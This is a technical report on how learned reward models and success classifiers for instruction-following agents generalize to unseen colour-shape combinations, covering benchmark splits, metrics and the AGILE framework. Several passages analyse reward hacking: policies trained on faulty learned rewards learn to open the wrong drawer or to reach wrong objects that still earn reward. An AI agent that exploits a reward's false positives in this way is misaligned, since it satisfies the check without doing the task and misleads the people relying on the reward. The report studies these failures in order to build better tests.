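# Compositional generalization of learned instruction rewards to unseen attribute-object combinations

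## Learned rewards, instructions and unseen combinations

Compositional generalization of learned instruction rewards is the ability of a trained reward function to handle an instruction whose words appeared in its training examples, but never together. The function is a machine-learning model that takes an instruction, such as "find the red ball", and an observation of the world, usually an image, and returns a number that an artificial agent receives as its reward. If the training examples contained red boxes and blue balls but no red balls, a model that generalizes compositionally will still accept a red ball and reject a blue one for that instruction. These rewards are used in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent tries actions and shifts towards those that bring more reward.

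### Why learn the reward

For a single fixed task, a programmer can often write the reward by hand, such as one point when the ball is in the box. Instructions make this harder because the program must decide, for every admissible sentence and every state of the world, whether the state satisfies the sentence. *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward* (Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues, 2018) points out that such a program is in effect a full interpreter of the instruction language. In its example, "build an L-like shape from red blocks", the L can be anywhere and face any direction, with irrelevant blue blocks around it, and still count as success. In a task the paper built around such shapes, 36 instructions covered about 390 million correct end states. A programmer could still have written that reward with enough effort, but ordinary language is ambiguous and incomplete,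 so writing a reward for it would first require solving language understanding.

People who could not define an L-like shape in code can still label pictures of one, and a model can learn the reward from those labels, as in Bahdanau and colleagues' AGILE framework. An interpreter with one rule for "red" and another for "ball" covers the red ball as soon as both rules exist, but a model fitted to examples is not guaranteed to cover combinations it hasn't seen.

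### Judging success and achieving it

A *reward model* is a learned function that takes an instruction and an observation and returns a reward for training an agent. A *success classifier*, or success detector, is a reward model that gives a yes-or-no judgment of whether the agent has carried out the instruction. The *policy* is the part of the agent that chooses actions.

Given the instruction "find the red ball", the policy has to search the room, steer around the furniture and stop in front of the right object. The success classifier only has to judge from the final view whether the object in front of the agent is red and is a ball. Either part can therefore fail while the other works. A table pushed into the path may stop the policy from reaching the ball without affecting the classifier, and a policy trained with a faulty classifier may navigate well but go to the blue ball.

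Experiments have shown both kinds of failure. Bahdanau and colleagues trained a policy and a reward model in a grid world of movable blocks, then made all red squares immovable. The policy's success rate on instructions that referred to a red square fell from 98% to 52%. It rose to 69.3% after further training with the old reward model, now frozen, as the only source of reward. Because these figures measure the policy's behaviour, they are only indirect evidence that the reward model still worked in the altered world. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite case, in which robot policies trained on a learned reward to open a middle drawer became more and more likely to pull out the upper one.

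A result about how a policy generalizes therefore doesn't show how a learned reward generalizes, or vice versa. Much of the best-known work on unseen combinations tested only policies. For example, Hill, Lampinen and colleagues (2019), in *Environmental Drivers of Systematicity and Generalisation in a Situated Agent*, tested whether an agent could find a red ball after training on other colours and shapes, but they programmed the reward.

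### Atoms, compounds and systematicity

The usual vocabulary comes from research on language. *Measuring Compositional Generalization* (Keysers, Schärli and colleagues, 2019) calls the primitive elements of an example its *atoms* and the ways of combining them its *compounds*. A question-answering system might train on "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?" and then be tested on "Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger?", which combines familiar elements in a new way. In this report, the atoms are single concepts (red, ball, lift) and the compounds are pairings such as "red ball" or "lift the ball". Compositional generalization is the correct handling of new compounds built from known atoms. A *held-out combination* is a pairing that the experimenter reserves for testing, and a test is *zero-shot* if the model gets no further training on the new instruction.

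Systematicity is an older word for much the same thing. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn observed that people who can understand some sentences can also understand certain others. Any native English speaker who can say that John loves the girl can also say that the girl loves John, whereas a student learning a language from a phrase book could memorize any part of it without the rest. They explained this by arguing that thoughts, like sentences, have parts, and that a part makes roughly the same contribution wherever it occurs. For example, "is a red square" is true of a thing exactly when "is red" and "is a square" are both true of it. They argued that neural networks do not explain why a mind that can have one such thought can have the others, and could at best describe how a brain implements a symbolic system.

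*Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) argues that neural networks still lack human-like systematic compositionality. In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) distinguish two questions that are often conflated in this debate, namely whether a system behaves correctly on new combinations and whether anything about its construction explains why it does. For example, a lookup table that lists all four sentences of a four-sentence language behaves perfectly, but nothing about its construction explains why the language has those sentences. Goodale and Mascarenhas also re-examined a network that Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni proposed in 2023 as an answer to the challenge. The network translates strings of invented words into rows of coloured discs. Of 100 randomly generated test strings, it translated 51 correctly under every assignment of words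 to meanings, 24 under only some assignments and 25 under none.

The behavioural question matters most for training an agent, because the policy receives the same reward whatever produced it. Behavioural generalization is a matter of degree, as the split of 51, 24 and 25 shows. Hill and colleagues ask how far a network generalizes and under what conditions, rather than treating generalization as a yes-or-no property of neural networks. The same approach suits reward models.

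### A table with one cell held out

Take three colours and three shapes, which give nine objects and nine instructions of the form "find the red ball".

| | ball | box | key |
|---|---|---|---|
| **red** | held out | training | training |
| **blue** | training | training | training |
| **green** | training | training | training |

The red ball never appears in training, in either the instructions or the scenes. A success classifier receives an instruction and the object in front of the agent, and outputs yes or no. We can compare how three possible classifiers respond to the instruction "find the red ball" when the agent stands before each of the nine objects.

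| Classifier | Outputs yes when | Objects accepted | Correct outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-word | colour and shape both match | red ball | 9 of 9 |
| Colour-blind | shape matches | red, blue and green ball | 7 of 9 |
| Lookup | the pair is among the eight memorized | none | 8 of 9 |

The two-word classifier treats "red ball" as a conjunction of two tests, as Fodor and Pylyshyn treat "red square". The lookup classifier works like their phrase book. It has no entry for "red ball", so it rejects everything. A real network that has memorized its examples may instead respond to the most similar stored pair and accept a blue ball or a red box.

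Training results may not distinguish these classifiers. The two-word and lookup classifiers make no mistakes on the eight training pairs. The colour-blind classifier errs only when a scene shows the right shape in the wrong colour, which may be rare in training. Suppose half the training examples are successes, and one failure in fifty shows the right shape in the wrong colour. The colour-blind classifier is then wrong on 2% of the failures and none of the successes, so its training accuracy is 99%.

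The choice of test objects matters as much as the choice of held-out cell. The colour-blind classifier would pass a test that showed only the red ball, because it accepts a ball of any colour. Testing it on a blue ball exposes the fault. The blue ball is a *hard negative*, a failure that differs from success in only one respect. Hill and colleagues included such cases by giving the agent two objects, the target and a *distractor* (an object to which the instruction does not refer). In some trials, the distractor shared the target's colour or shape.

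The share of correct outputs, in the table's last column, can be misleading. The lookup classifier scores higher than the colour-blind one, eight to seven, although it fails to recognize the only success.

### Accuracy when success is rare

That oddity grows with the number of failures. Early in training, an agent visits many states, few of which fulfil the instruction. For example, 20 of 1,000 states might be successes, and a success classifier might accept 95% of the successes and 5% of the failures.

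| | Classifier accepts | Classifier rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **20 successes** | 19 | 1 |
| **980 failures** | 49 | 931 |

The classifier is right on 19 + 931 = 950 of the 1,000 states, an accuracy of 95%, but a classifier that rejected every state would have an accuracy of 98%. Its *recall*, the share of successes that it accepts, is also 95%. Only 19 of the 68 states it accepts are successes, so its *precision*, the share of accepted states that are successes, is 19/68, or about 28%. The other 49 are *false positives*, states that the reward model accepts although the agent has not carried out the instruction. The *F1 score*, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is 2 × 0.28 × 0.95 / (0.28 + 0.95), or about 0.43.

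Precision is low here because successes are rare. On a balanced test set of 500 successes and 500 failures, the same classifier would reach 95% precision and 95% recall. To reach 90% precision on the original thousand states at the same recall, its false positive rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.2%.

Precision and F1 are better guides than accuracy, but they too pool all failures together, and unseen combinations call for a finer count. Luo and colleagues show what pooling can hide. They scored a robot policy's attempts at the middle drawer with Robometer, a general-purpose reward model for robots, and computed the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failure. It was 0.850, where 0.5 is chance. Between successes and wrong-object failures, in which the robot opened a different drawer, it was only 0.539. The overall figure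 is a weighted average:

AUROC(all failures) = λ × AUROC(wrong-object failures) + (1 − λ) × AUROC(other failures)

where λ is the share of failures that involve the wrong object. The starting policy succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%, so λ is about 0.17, and the AUROC on the remaining failures works out at about 0.91. Most of those were attempts that got nowhere, which are easy to tell from success. When Luo and colleagues changed the instruction to name the upper drawer, Robometer still gave higher scores to executions that had opened the middle one. Its output depended on the kind of task and hardly on which drawer the instruction named, much like the colour-blind classifier's. This is a measurement of the reward model itself.

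### What a policy learns from a faulty reward

If a policy were trained on the classifier of the thousand states, more than two-thirds of the states it was rewarded for would be failures, at least at first. What it finally learned would depend on which of the 68 states it could reach most easily. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of faulty automatic graders in language-model training, makes the general point that a policy can exploit a systematic false positive only if it can reach the input that triggers it.

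False positives do more harm than *false negatives*, the successes that a reward model rejects. Lin, Baweja and Held (2019) explain in *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State* that a false positive keeps drawing the agent back to a state that does not achieve the task, whereas an agent that misses its reward at one success can still learn from others. When they randomly flipped rewards in a robot-arm reaching task, the policy still learned under a very high rate of false negatives, but its performance dropped sharply as the rate of false positives rose. The base rate again explains part of the asymmetry, since equal error rates produce far more false positives than false negatives when nearly every state is a failure.

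Later work with instruction-following agents in games supports this. In *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) found that a learned model rewarded agents in the game *Montezuma's Revenge* even for falling off cliffs. They add that their tasks may overstate the harm because true reward was extremely rare. Bahdanau and colleagues, however, suspect that their reward model's many false positives early in training helped the policy by giving it easy goals first. Their model's errors shrank because it kept learning from the policy's failures, which a frozen model cannot do.

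Errors on combinations are systematic, as the colour-blind classifier shows. Suppose that an untrained policy, told to find the red ball, ends at the red ball in 5% of episodes, at a ball of another colour in 10%, and at no ball in 85%. A standard form of reinforcement learning penalizes the policy for straying from its starting behaviour. Its ideal solution multiplies the starting probability of each behaviour by e^(r/β), where r is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. Because the colour-blind classifier gives every ball the same reward, the trained policy still ends at a wrong ball twice as often as at the red one. As β shrinks, the policy approaches 33% red balls and 67% wrong ones. Measuring only the success rate would miss this error, because that rate rises more than sixfold.

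Luo and colleagues observed this pattern in a simulated robot. Training on Robometer raised success at the middle drawer by 10.2 percentage points and wrong-drawer openings by 10.9 points. Training on the simulator's own record of task completion raised success by 13.9 points and barely changed wrong-drawer openings. On a physical robot arm, the starting policy opened the wrong drawer in 8.3% of trials and the Robometer-trained policies in 24.2%. The formula explains this pattern, because under gentle optimization an outcome becomes more common if its average reward exceeds that of the behaviour it can replace. The average reward was 0.61 for wrong-drawer attempts, 0.64 for successes and 0.32 for all attempts, so both outcomes became more common and replaced attempts that had achieved nothing.

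The lookup classifier instead never rewards anything under "find the red ball", so the policy learns nothing from that instruction and can only apply what it learned from the other eight. That may still be enough for the agent to succeed at a combination that its reward model cannot recognize. *SOLE-R1* (2026), a study of video-and-language models as robot rewards, similarly distinguishes training runs in which the reward model reports success that did not happen from runs in which its reward is too weak to learn from. General-purpose models such as GPT-5 and Gemini failed mainly by reporting false successes.

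A natural way to reduce false positives is to require more confidence before giving a reward. *VLAW* (2026) reports that a fine-tuned success classifier for robots predicted success too often when its yes-or-no answers were used directly, and that requiring a probability above 0.8 for "yes" substantially reduced the false positives. This works if the wrong states score lower than the right ones. A colour-blind model scores the blue ball as high as the red, so no threshold separates them. Robometer's published training recipe ends an episode as a success once the model's success probability passes 0.6. On a set of Luo and colleagues' drawer attempts, 73% of the successes passed that threshold, as did 89% of the attempts that had opened the wrong drawer.

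## How held-out combination tests are built

The table of nine objects in the previous section had one empty cell, the red ball. A real benchmark can have hundreds of instructions, and its designer must decide which to withhold, whether the withheld objects may still appear in the images, and what else to put in the room. Depending on these choices, a high score may show that a model combined "red" with "ball", or only that it could pass the test without doing so.

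### Withholding instructions at random

The simplest method is to set aside a random share of the instructions. Bahdanau and colleagues did this in GridLU, the grid world they used for their reward-learning experiments. Its blocks come in three shapes and three colours, and a typical instruction is to put a red circle north of a blue square. They withheld 10% of the 990 instructions the grammar produces. The trained agent followed the withheld instructions as well as the others, which measures how well the policy generalizes rather than the reward model.

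A random split withholds sentences, and a sentence can be new even if every colour-shape pair in it appears in training. If *m* instructions mention the red circle, the chance that a 10% draw removes all of them is about 0.1 to the power *m*, or 10% for one instruction and 0.1% for three. In GridLU, *m* is much larger. A phrase for a block can give its shape, its colour or both, so there are 3 + 3 + 9 = 15 phrases. The instruction counts that Bahdanau and colleagues report imply that "red circle" occurs in 122 instructions, of which 10 relate a block to the agent and 112 relate two blocks to each other. The withheld set contains only 99 instructions, so it cannot hold all 122, and on average about 110 stay in training.

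Every instruction in the grammar also has a synonym. A red circle is north of a blue square exactly when the blue square is south of the red circle, and the 990 instructions include both sentences. For about 90% of the withheld instructions, the training set therefore includes another sentence with the same goal states. The test still has some value because the model has to treat the two sentences as equivalent, but it tests new sentences rather than new attribute-object pairs, which would have to be withheld from training.

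### Withholding pairs

Hill and colleagues used a crossed split. They reserved two of ten colours (red and green) and two of ten shapes (the hat and the ice lolly). Training could include any pair with at most one reserved member, which gives 8 × 8 + 2 × 8 + 8 × 2 = 96 pairs. The test used the other four pairs (red hat, green hat, red ice lolly and green ice lolly). During training, the agent could have seen "red" with eight other shapes and "hat" with eight other colours. The design's weakness is that every test episode uses one of the same four pairs, so adding episodes makes the score for those pairs more precise but tells us little about how a different four would have fared.

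Another approach is to withhold one type of object for each colour. Spilsbury and Ilin (2022), in *Compositional Generalization in Grounded Language Learning via Induced Model Sparsity*, did this in BabyAI, a grid world in which an agent receives instructions such as "go to a red box". Six colours and three types of object make 18 pairs, and each pair can be worded with "a" or "the", which gives 36 instructions. They withheld the red ball, green box, blue key, purple ball, grey box and yellow key, leaving 12 pairs for training and 6 for testing.

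The two designs differ in how well the test isolates the act of combining. *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, the paper by Keysers and colleagues that supplied the terms "atom" and "compound", also offers a way to quantify this. *Towards Compositionally Generalizable Semantic Parsing in Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, presents it as an answer to the problem that benchmarks with hand-made splits are hard to compare. If an atom or compound makes up a share *p* of the training set and a share *q* of the test set, the divergence between the sets is

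divergence = 1 − Σ p^α q^(1−α)

where the sum runs over all atoms or over all compounds. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. Keysers and colleagues set α to 0.5 for atoms. For compounds they set it to 0.1, so that the result depends mainly on whether a test compound occurred in training at all, and much less on how often. A good split has high compound divergence and an atom divergence near zero, so that the words are as common in the test as in training and only their combinations are new.

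We can apply the formula to the splits described so far if we treat each colour-shape pair as a compound and assume all pairs within a set are equally frequent.

| Split | Training pairs | Test pairs | Atom divergence | Compound divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, GridLU | 9 | 9 | near 0 | near 0 |
| One cell, red ball | 8 | 1 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Crossed, Hill and colleagues | 96 | 4 | 0.59 | 1 |
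| One per colour, BabyAI | 12 | 6 | 0 | 1 |

In the crossed split, "red" occurs in 8 of the 96 training pairs but in half of the test pairs. A model that recognizes red poorly would therefore score lower on the test for a reason unrelated to combination. The BabyAI split avoids this problem because each colour makes up a sixth of both sets and each type of object makes up a third. A drop in the score is then easier to attribute to the new pairings.

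A designer can also choose the pairs by hand, as in the simulated world Playground, where particular pairs and verbs were chosen. If every word keeps roughly its usual frequency in training, this again gives high compound divergence with little or no atom divergence. For larger languages, researchers use a program to search for the split. *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025), for example, uses splits that maximize compound divergence on SCAN, a set of text commands paired with action sequences.

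### What happened in BabyAI

Spilsbury and Ilin trained agents to imitate an expert and counted an episode as a success if, within 64 steps, the agent reached the right object and signalled that it was done. Signalling in front of the wrong cell ended the episode in failure. Two standard networks did worse on the six new pairs than on the familiar ones, although one, a Transformer, closed much of the gap when it had many demonstrations. Spilsbury and Ilin's own agent needed only 50 demonstrations per instruction to nearly match how standard networks perform on familiar pairs with about 2,500, and it maintained that performance on the new pairs.

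Those results concern the agents' behaviour. Spilsbury and Ilin also tested the part of the agent that finds the goal, separately from the part that plans the route. This module receives the instruction and the grid and marks the cells that match the instruction. They compared five designs for the module using a version of the F1 score.

| Goal-finding module | F1, familiar pairs | F1, new pairs |
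|---|---|---|
| FiLM | 0.983 | 0.015 |
| Transformer | 1.000 | 0.799 |
| Sparse attention | 0.974 | 0.069 |
| Factored attention | 0.891 | 0.739 |
| Sparse factored attention | 0.951 | 0.951 |

The last row is their own design. For every cell, the module scores how well the instruction matches the object's colour and, separately, its type, each from 0 to 1, and multiplies the two scores. For "red ball", a red box scores high for colour and low for type, so the product is low. This is a learned version of the previous section's two-word classifier. A penalty on unnecessary links between words and attributes makes the module less likely to associate "box" with blue just because the two often appeared together.

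FiLM is a standard technique that uses the instruction to rescale the layers of an image-processing network. It had a higher F1 score on familiar pairs than Spilsbury and Ilin's design, but it identified almost none of the new pairs. Because BabyAI supplies colour and type as separate inputs, the network did not have to extract them from pixels, so the failure must lie in how it combined them with the words. Bahdanau and colleagues also used FiLM, but arranged it in small modules that followed the structure of each instruction. For their random split, they reported only the policy's performance. The two results are therefore not directly comparable, but they suggest caution in treating success on a random split as evidence about performance on new pairs.

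The BabyAI figures come close to measuring a reward model. Spilsbury and Ilin trained the goal-finding module inside a discriminator, a network that learns to classify whether a final state fulfils an instruction, as a success classifier does. But the F1 scores measure only how well the module locates the goal on the grid. Classifying the agent's final state also depends on a second module, which identifies the cell the agent is facing.

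### What the distractor adds

Suppose a policy ignores colour and has to find the red hat in a room with two objects. If the other object is a red ice lolly, the policy always chooses correctly because only one object is a hat. If the other object is a green hat, the policy has to guess and is right half the time. It therefore scores 75% on an even mix of these trials, as does a policy that ignores shape. A score of 75% on new pairs is better than the 50% expected from guessing, but it is not evidence that the policy uses both words.

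More generally, the colour-blind policy scores 1 − *h*/2, where *h* is the share of trials in which the distractor has the target's shape. GridLU draws its distractor at random from the nine kinds of block. In the simplest episodes, with one target and one distractor, the generator discards pairs that are identical. Two of the eight remaining kinds of distractor share the target's shape, so *h* is 1/4, and a colour-blind policy would choose the right block in 87.5% of the episodes whose instruction gives both colour and shape. Hill and colleagues' mix of distractors, by contrast, made both words necessary.

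The same arithmetic applies to a success classifier. Suppose the agent is at the target in half the test cases and at a distractor in the other half, with the two kinds of distractor equally common. A colour-blind classifier accepts every target and every distractor of the right shape, so its accuracy is 75%, its recall 100% and its precision 67%. Only a separate error count for each kind of distractor would show that the classifier ignores colour.

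### gSCAN and its splits

The most widely studied benchmark of this kind is gSCAN ("grounded SCAN"). *A Benchmark for Systematic Generalization in Grounded Language Understanding* (Ruis, Andreas and colleagues, 2020) pairs commands such as "walk to the small red circle cautiously" with a six-by-six grid containing circles, squares and cylinders in four colours and four sizes. A network reads the command and a symbolic description of the grid and must produce the whole sequence of actions. It learns from more than 300,000 demonstrations and has no reward model. A test counts as correct only if every action matches, so all gSCAN scores measure behaviour.

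Several tests share one training set, and each test withholds something different. The table shows how the scores changed. The middle column gives scores for a Transformer that Qiu, Hu and colleagues tested in *Systematic Generalization on gSCAN* (2021). The last column gives scores for a method that Spilsbury, Marttinen and Ilin proposed in *Generating Demonstrations for In-Context Compositional Generalization in Grounded Language Learning* (2023).

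| Withheld from training | Ruis and colleagues, baseline | Qiu and colleagues | Spilsbury and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random split) | 97.7% | 99.95% | 100% |
| The phrase "yellow square" | 55.0% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Red squares as targets | 23.5% | 99.3% | 98% |
| Circles of size 2 called "small" | 35.0% | 99.0% | 99% |
| Pushing squares of size 3 | 92.5% | 99.98% | 99% |
| Targets to the south-west | 0% | 0% | 3% |
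| "Pull" with "while spinning" | 22.7% | 22.2% | 80% |
| "Cautiously", except for one example | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The 2020 baseline followed familiar commands almost perfectly but failed on most of the new combinations. It did well on pushing squares of size 3, which are heavy and need two pushes per cell, by transferring what it had learned in training from pulling such squares and pushing other heavy objects. On "yellow square" it averaged 55% over three runs, with a standard deviation of 39 points. The same network trained on the same data could apparently learn very different solutions depending on its random starting point, so one run on one withheld pair is weak evidence.

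A year later, Qiu and colleagues nearly solved the colour and shape splits. They let information flow in both directions between the command and the grid, whereas earlier networks had only used the command to search the grid. When they removed this exchange, the scores on yellow and red squares fell to 31% and 32%, though the score on the random split stayed near 97%. Their results also depended on a large training set, and the scores on most splits dropped markedly when they used less than about 40% of it.

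The remaining failures have less to do with recognizing the target, so the low exact-match scores are not evidence that the network misidentified the object. On "pull while spinning", the Transformer of Qiu and colleagues ended at the right position in 88% of cases, although only 22% of its action sequences were correct. For "cautiously", the figures were 98% and 0%.

Spilsbury and colleagues describe the difference as one between inductive and productive generalization. A system generalizes inductively when it gives a familiar kind of output for a new combination of inputs, and productively when it generates a sequence of outputs that it has never generated before, such as four left turns followed by a pull. Their method generates related commands for the same grid, such as pulling the target in another manner or pushing it while spinning. A first network solves these commands, and a second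 network receives the solutions as examples. This raised the score on "pull while spinning" from 22% to 80%. When they removed the examples that contained the right verb, the score fell to 21%.

A success classifier outputs only yes or no, so it doesn't have to produce new sequences of actions. The splits on colour, shape and size are therefore the better guide to how it generalizes, and the later policies do well on them. A classifier that judged whether an agent had pulled something while spinning would still have to recognize an unseen pattern of movement in its input.

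### When the test does not need both words

In *ReaSCAN*, Wu, Ong and colleagues (2021) analysed gSCAN's test examples and found that, in two of the tests, more than a third of the examples did not require the combination they were supposed to measure. For the withheld phrase "yellow square", an agent needed both words to identify the target in only 62.7% of cases. The colour alone was enough in 25.2%, because nothing else in the grid was yellow. The shape alone was enough in 10.6%, and either word would do in 1.4%. For red squares, an agent needed both words in 62.5% of cases.

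In Ruis and colleagues' red-square split, the baseline's success rate varied with the wording of the command. It succeeded in 53% of cases when the command said only "square", about what it would get by choosing at random between two objects, and in 8.5% when the command said "red square". The overall rate of 23.5% combines both kinds of command.

ReaSCAN, the benchmark that Wu and colleagues built in response, adds distractors that become the target if a model misreads one attribute. Its commands are also longer and refer to objects by their relations to others. The strongest earlier network scored 80% on gSCAN's red squares but 42% on ReaSCAN's version. The longer commands may explain part of that drop. A cleaner comparison changes only the distractors. On commands with two relative clauses and no withheld combinations, a simpler network scored 53% with the carefully chosen distractors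 and 90% with random ones.

Qiu and colleagues also made a harder version of gSCAN, with commands such as "walk to the blue square north of the red circle". Their Transformer scored 64% when red squares were new as targets or reference points, and 50% when the phrase "yellow square" was new. Removing the two-way exchange between command and grid lowered both scores. The same change raised scores on two splits with new spatial relations from 59% and 50% to 86% and 87%, so an architecture that helps with one kind of new combination can hurt with another.

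Models soon did well on these harder tests too. A plain Transformer that Spilsbury and colleagues trained as a baseline scored 92% on ReaSCAN's red squares, and 99% and 100% on the two colour-shape splits of Qiu and colleagues. By 2023, new colour-shape pairs in symbolic grids were no longer a serious obstacle for policies with enough demonstrations. It is less clear how far this applies to reward models, because many of them work from camera images, which do not provide colour and shape as separate inputs.

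### Withholding a pair from the words or from the images

gSCAN withholds yellow squares and red squares in different ways. Yellow squares were the target of 16,725 training commands, but those commands always called them "the square" rather than "the yellow square". The network could learn what a yellow square looks like and how to reach one, so only the phrase was new at test time. Red squares were never the target in training, although they often appeared in the background. In one of their grid-world experiments, Hill and colleagues kept half of the colour-shape pairs out of training as both targets and distractors, so the objects themselves were also new.

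An agent that has never seen a red ball may fail because it recognizes the object poorly, even if it understands the phrase. Including red balls in the background during training reduces that risk, but it can create another for a reward model. If red balls appear in training only as distractors, then whenever the agent stops in front of one, the target is a different object and the correct label is "no". A success classifier can fit all these examples by learning to reject red balls whatever the instruction, and it will then reject them even when a red ball is the target.

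The gSCAN baseline may have learned something similar. It scored 8.5% on commands for "the red square", about half of what an agent would score by walking to a random object. This evidence is only suggestive, because it comes from behaviour and because the baseline did slightly better than chance on commands that also gave a size. A designer can avoid the problem by including the red ball in training scenes where the agent stops at something else. The ball then appears in both successes and failures, so its presence predicts neither.

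### What a test of the reward model needs

A test of a reward model needs labelled successes and labelled failures for the withheld pair. For the red ball, a minimal set looks like this:

| Instruction | Object in front of the agent | Correct output | A mistake suggests that the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| find the red ball | red ball | yes | does not recognize the new pair |
| find the red ball | blue ball | no | ignores colour |
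| find the red ball | red box | no | ignores shape |
| find the blue ball | red ball | no | ignores colour |
| find the red box | red ball | no | ignores shape |

The last two rows combine a familiar instruction with the new object. They matter because an agent in training will also approach the red ball when it should be looking for something else.

Recording a good policy yields few of these examples, because such a policy rarely stops at the wrong object. In a simulator such as BabyAI, a program can place the agent in front of each object and work out the label, because the simulator records every object's colour and shape. With real images, people have to stage the failures or find them. The drawer experiments of Luo and colleagues include such failures for a robot, and score wrong-drawer failures separately from successes. Guaranteeing that a combination is new is harder for a general-purpose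 reward model, because its training data may already contain it.

The number of failures in the test limits how low a false positive rate it can establish. If a classifier accepts none of *n* independent failures, its false positive rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. Correctly rejecting all of 60 blue balls therefore supports a claim that the rate is below about 5%. In the earlier example, where only 20 of 1,000 states were successes, the rate had to be about 0.2% to give 90% precision. Confirming that would require the classifier to reject about 1,500 blue balls without a mistake, and the result would still apply to only one pair.

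## Learning a reward from examples of completed instructions

A model can learn to reject the blue ball for the instruction "find the red ball" only if its training data includes evidence that the blue ball is wrong. Examples of success are easy to collect because people can photograph finished tasks, but nobody can list every way to fail. AGILE, the framework that Bahdanau and colleagues tested in GridLU, draws its examples of failure from the agent's own attempts.

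### How the reward model and the policy train together

AGILE stands for Adversarial Goal-Induced Learning from Examples. Bahdanau and colleagues published an early version in 2018 as *Learning to Follow Language Instructions with Adversarial Reward Induction*. It starts from a fixed set of pairs, each consisting of an instruction and an image of a grid that fulfils it. The images show only the end result and not the actions that led there. The reward model takes an instruction *c* and a state *s* and outputs D(*c*, *s*), its estimate of the probability that *s* fulfils *c*. Training then repeats four steps:

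1. The policy receives an instruction and a starting grid, and acts for 30 steps.
2. Every state on the way goes into a buffer of recent experience, together with the instruction.
3. The reward model trains on a batch that is half examples from the fixed set, with the label "yes", and half states from the buffer, with the label "no".
4. The policy receives a reward of 1 for every step at which D(*c*, *s*) exceeds 0.5 and 0 for every other step, and adjusts its behaviour.

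In the third step, the reward model minimizes a cross-entropy loss:

loss = average of −log D(*c*, *s*) over the examples + average of −log(1 − D(*c*, *s*)) over the agent's states

If the model assigns a state a probability of 0.9 of coming from the fixed set, that state adds 0.11 to the loss if it does come from the set and 2.30 if it comes from the agent. The method is adversarial because the policy is rewarded for reaching states that the model cannot distinguish from the examples. The method adapts generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), in which a network learns to distinguish an agent's behaviour from an expert's demonstrations. Because the agent receives the reward at every step, the best policy reaches a goal state quickly and stays there.

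### Why a good policy spoils the negatives

The label "no" is correct only while the policy fails. Once it succeeds, the buffer fills with goal states that carry the wrong label. The loss shows what follows. A model flexible enough to fit any data minimizes it with

D(*c*, *s*) = *p* / (*p* + *q*)

where *p* is the frequency of the pair among the examples and *q* its frequency in the agent's experience. Suppose a share *g* of the agent's states are goal states, spread over the possible goals in the same way as the examples. The model then gives each goal state a probability of 1/(1 + *g*). This is 0.95 when the agent is at a goal 5% of the time, and only 0.53 when it is there 90% of the time. A small imbalance is then enough to push a correct state below the threshold. If the policy always builds the nearest of several correct layouts, that layout may be twice as common in its experience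 as among the examples, and its probability falls to 1/(1 + 1.8), or 0.36. The agent has done as instructed and gets no reward.

A network with limited data can also learn to rely on features that have nothing to do with the task, as Xu and Denil (2019) explain in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*. When the agent's states closely resemble the expert's, the network can tell them apart only by such features. In camera images, a difference in lighting may be enough.

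AGILE ranks the agent's states by D and discards those with the highest scores, since these are the most likely to be unrecognized successes. The share it keeps is called the *anticipated negative rate*. Bahdanau and colleagues got their best results at 25%. At that rate, the model has to score 512 states and keep the 128 with the lowest scores to fill half a batch of 256.

A rough estimate may explain why such a low rate worked. Two random cells of GridLU's five-by-five grid are a little over three steps apart, so an agent needs about eight actions to fetch one block and put it beside another. About three-quarters of the episodes require this, and the rest only require the agent to move itself. A competent policy therefore takes about seven of its 30 steps, or roughly a quarter, to reach the goal. If half of the states were kept as failures, about half of those would really be successes.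 This fits the experiments, in which training started faster at higher rates but performance began to decline after 100 to 200 million steps, while at 25% it remained stable.

Xu and Denil avoid discarding anything. They treat the agent's states as unlabelled, a mixture of successes and failures in unknown places. If a share η of them are successes, then

"no" loss on all agent states = η × "no" loss on successes + (1 − η) × "no" loss on failures

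The expert's examples give an estimate of the "no" loss on successes. Subtracting η times this estimate from the average "no" loss on the agent's states leaves the part that comes from failures. For example, if η is 0.4 and the average "no" loss is 1.0 on the agent's states and 2.0 on the expert's, the failures contribute 1.0 − 0.4 × 2.0 = 0.2. In theory this difference cannot be negative, but it can become negative if the network overfits, so Xu and Denil put a lower limit on it. The user still has to choose η, like the anticipated negative rate in AGILE, although the true share of successes changes as the policy improves. On robot manipulation tasks, policies trained this way did much better than a strong GAIL baseline. The reward model in those experiments received no instruction, so the experiments did not test combinations of words.

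### What AGILE achieved in GridLU

The policy reached a success rate of 99.5% on its training instructions. A policy trained with the programmed reward, and with the additional task of predicting that reward, reached 99.9%. Bahdanau and colleagues also compared the reward model's judgments with the programmed reward during training, and the model's accuracy peaked at 99.5%. Unlike the policy's success rate, this accuracy measures the reward model directly, but only on training instructions and on states that the agent visited.

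The reward model was much less reliable at the start. In the first 20 million steps, its false positives ran at 20–50%, depending on the anticipated negative rate, while false negatives stayed below 3% throughout. The discarding rule may have contributed to the false positives. Nearly all of an untrained policy's states are failures, so keeping only the lowest-scoring quarter removes the failures that the model wrongly scores highly. The reward model did learn faster at first when the rule discarded less.

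AGILE also needed many examples. With 8,000, about eight for each of the 990 instructions, the policy's success rate reached 60%. The best performance took about 130,000 examples. Both results use the policy's highest success rate at any point in training.

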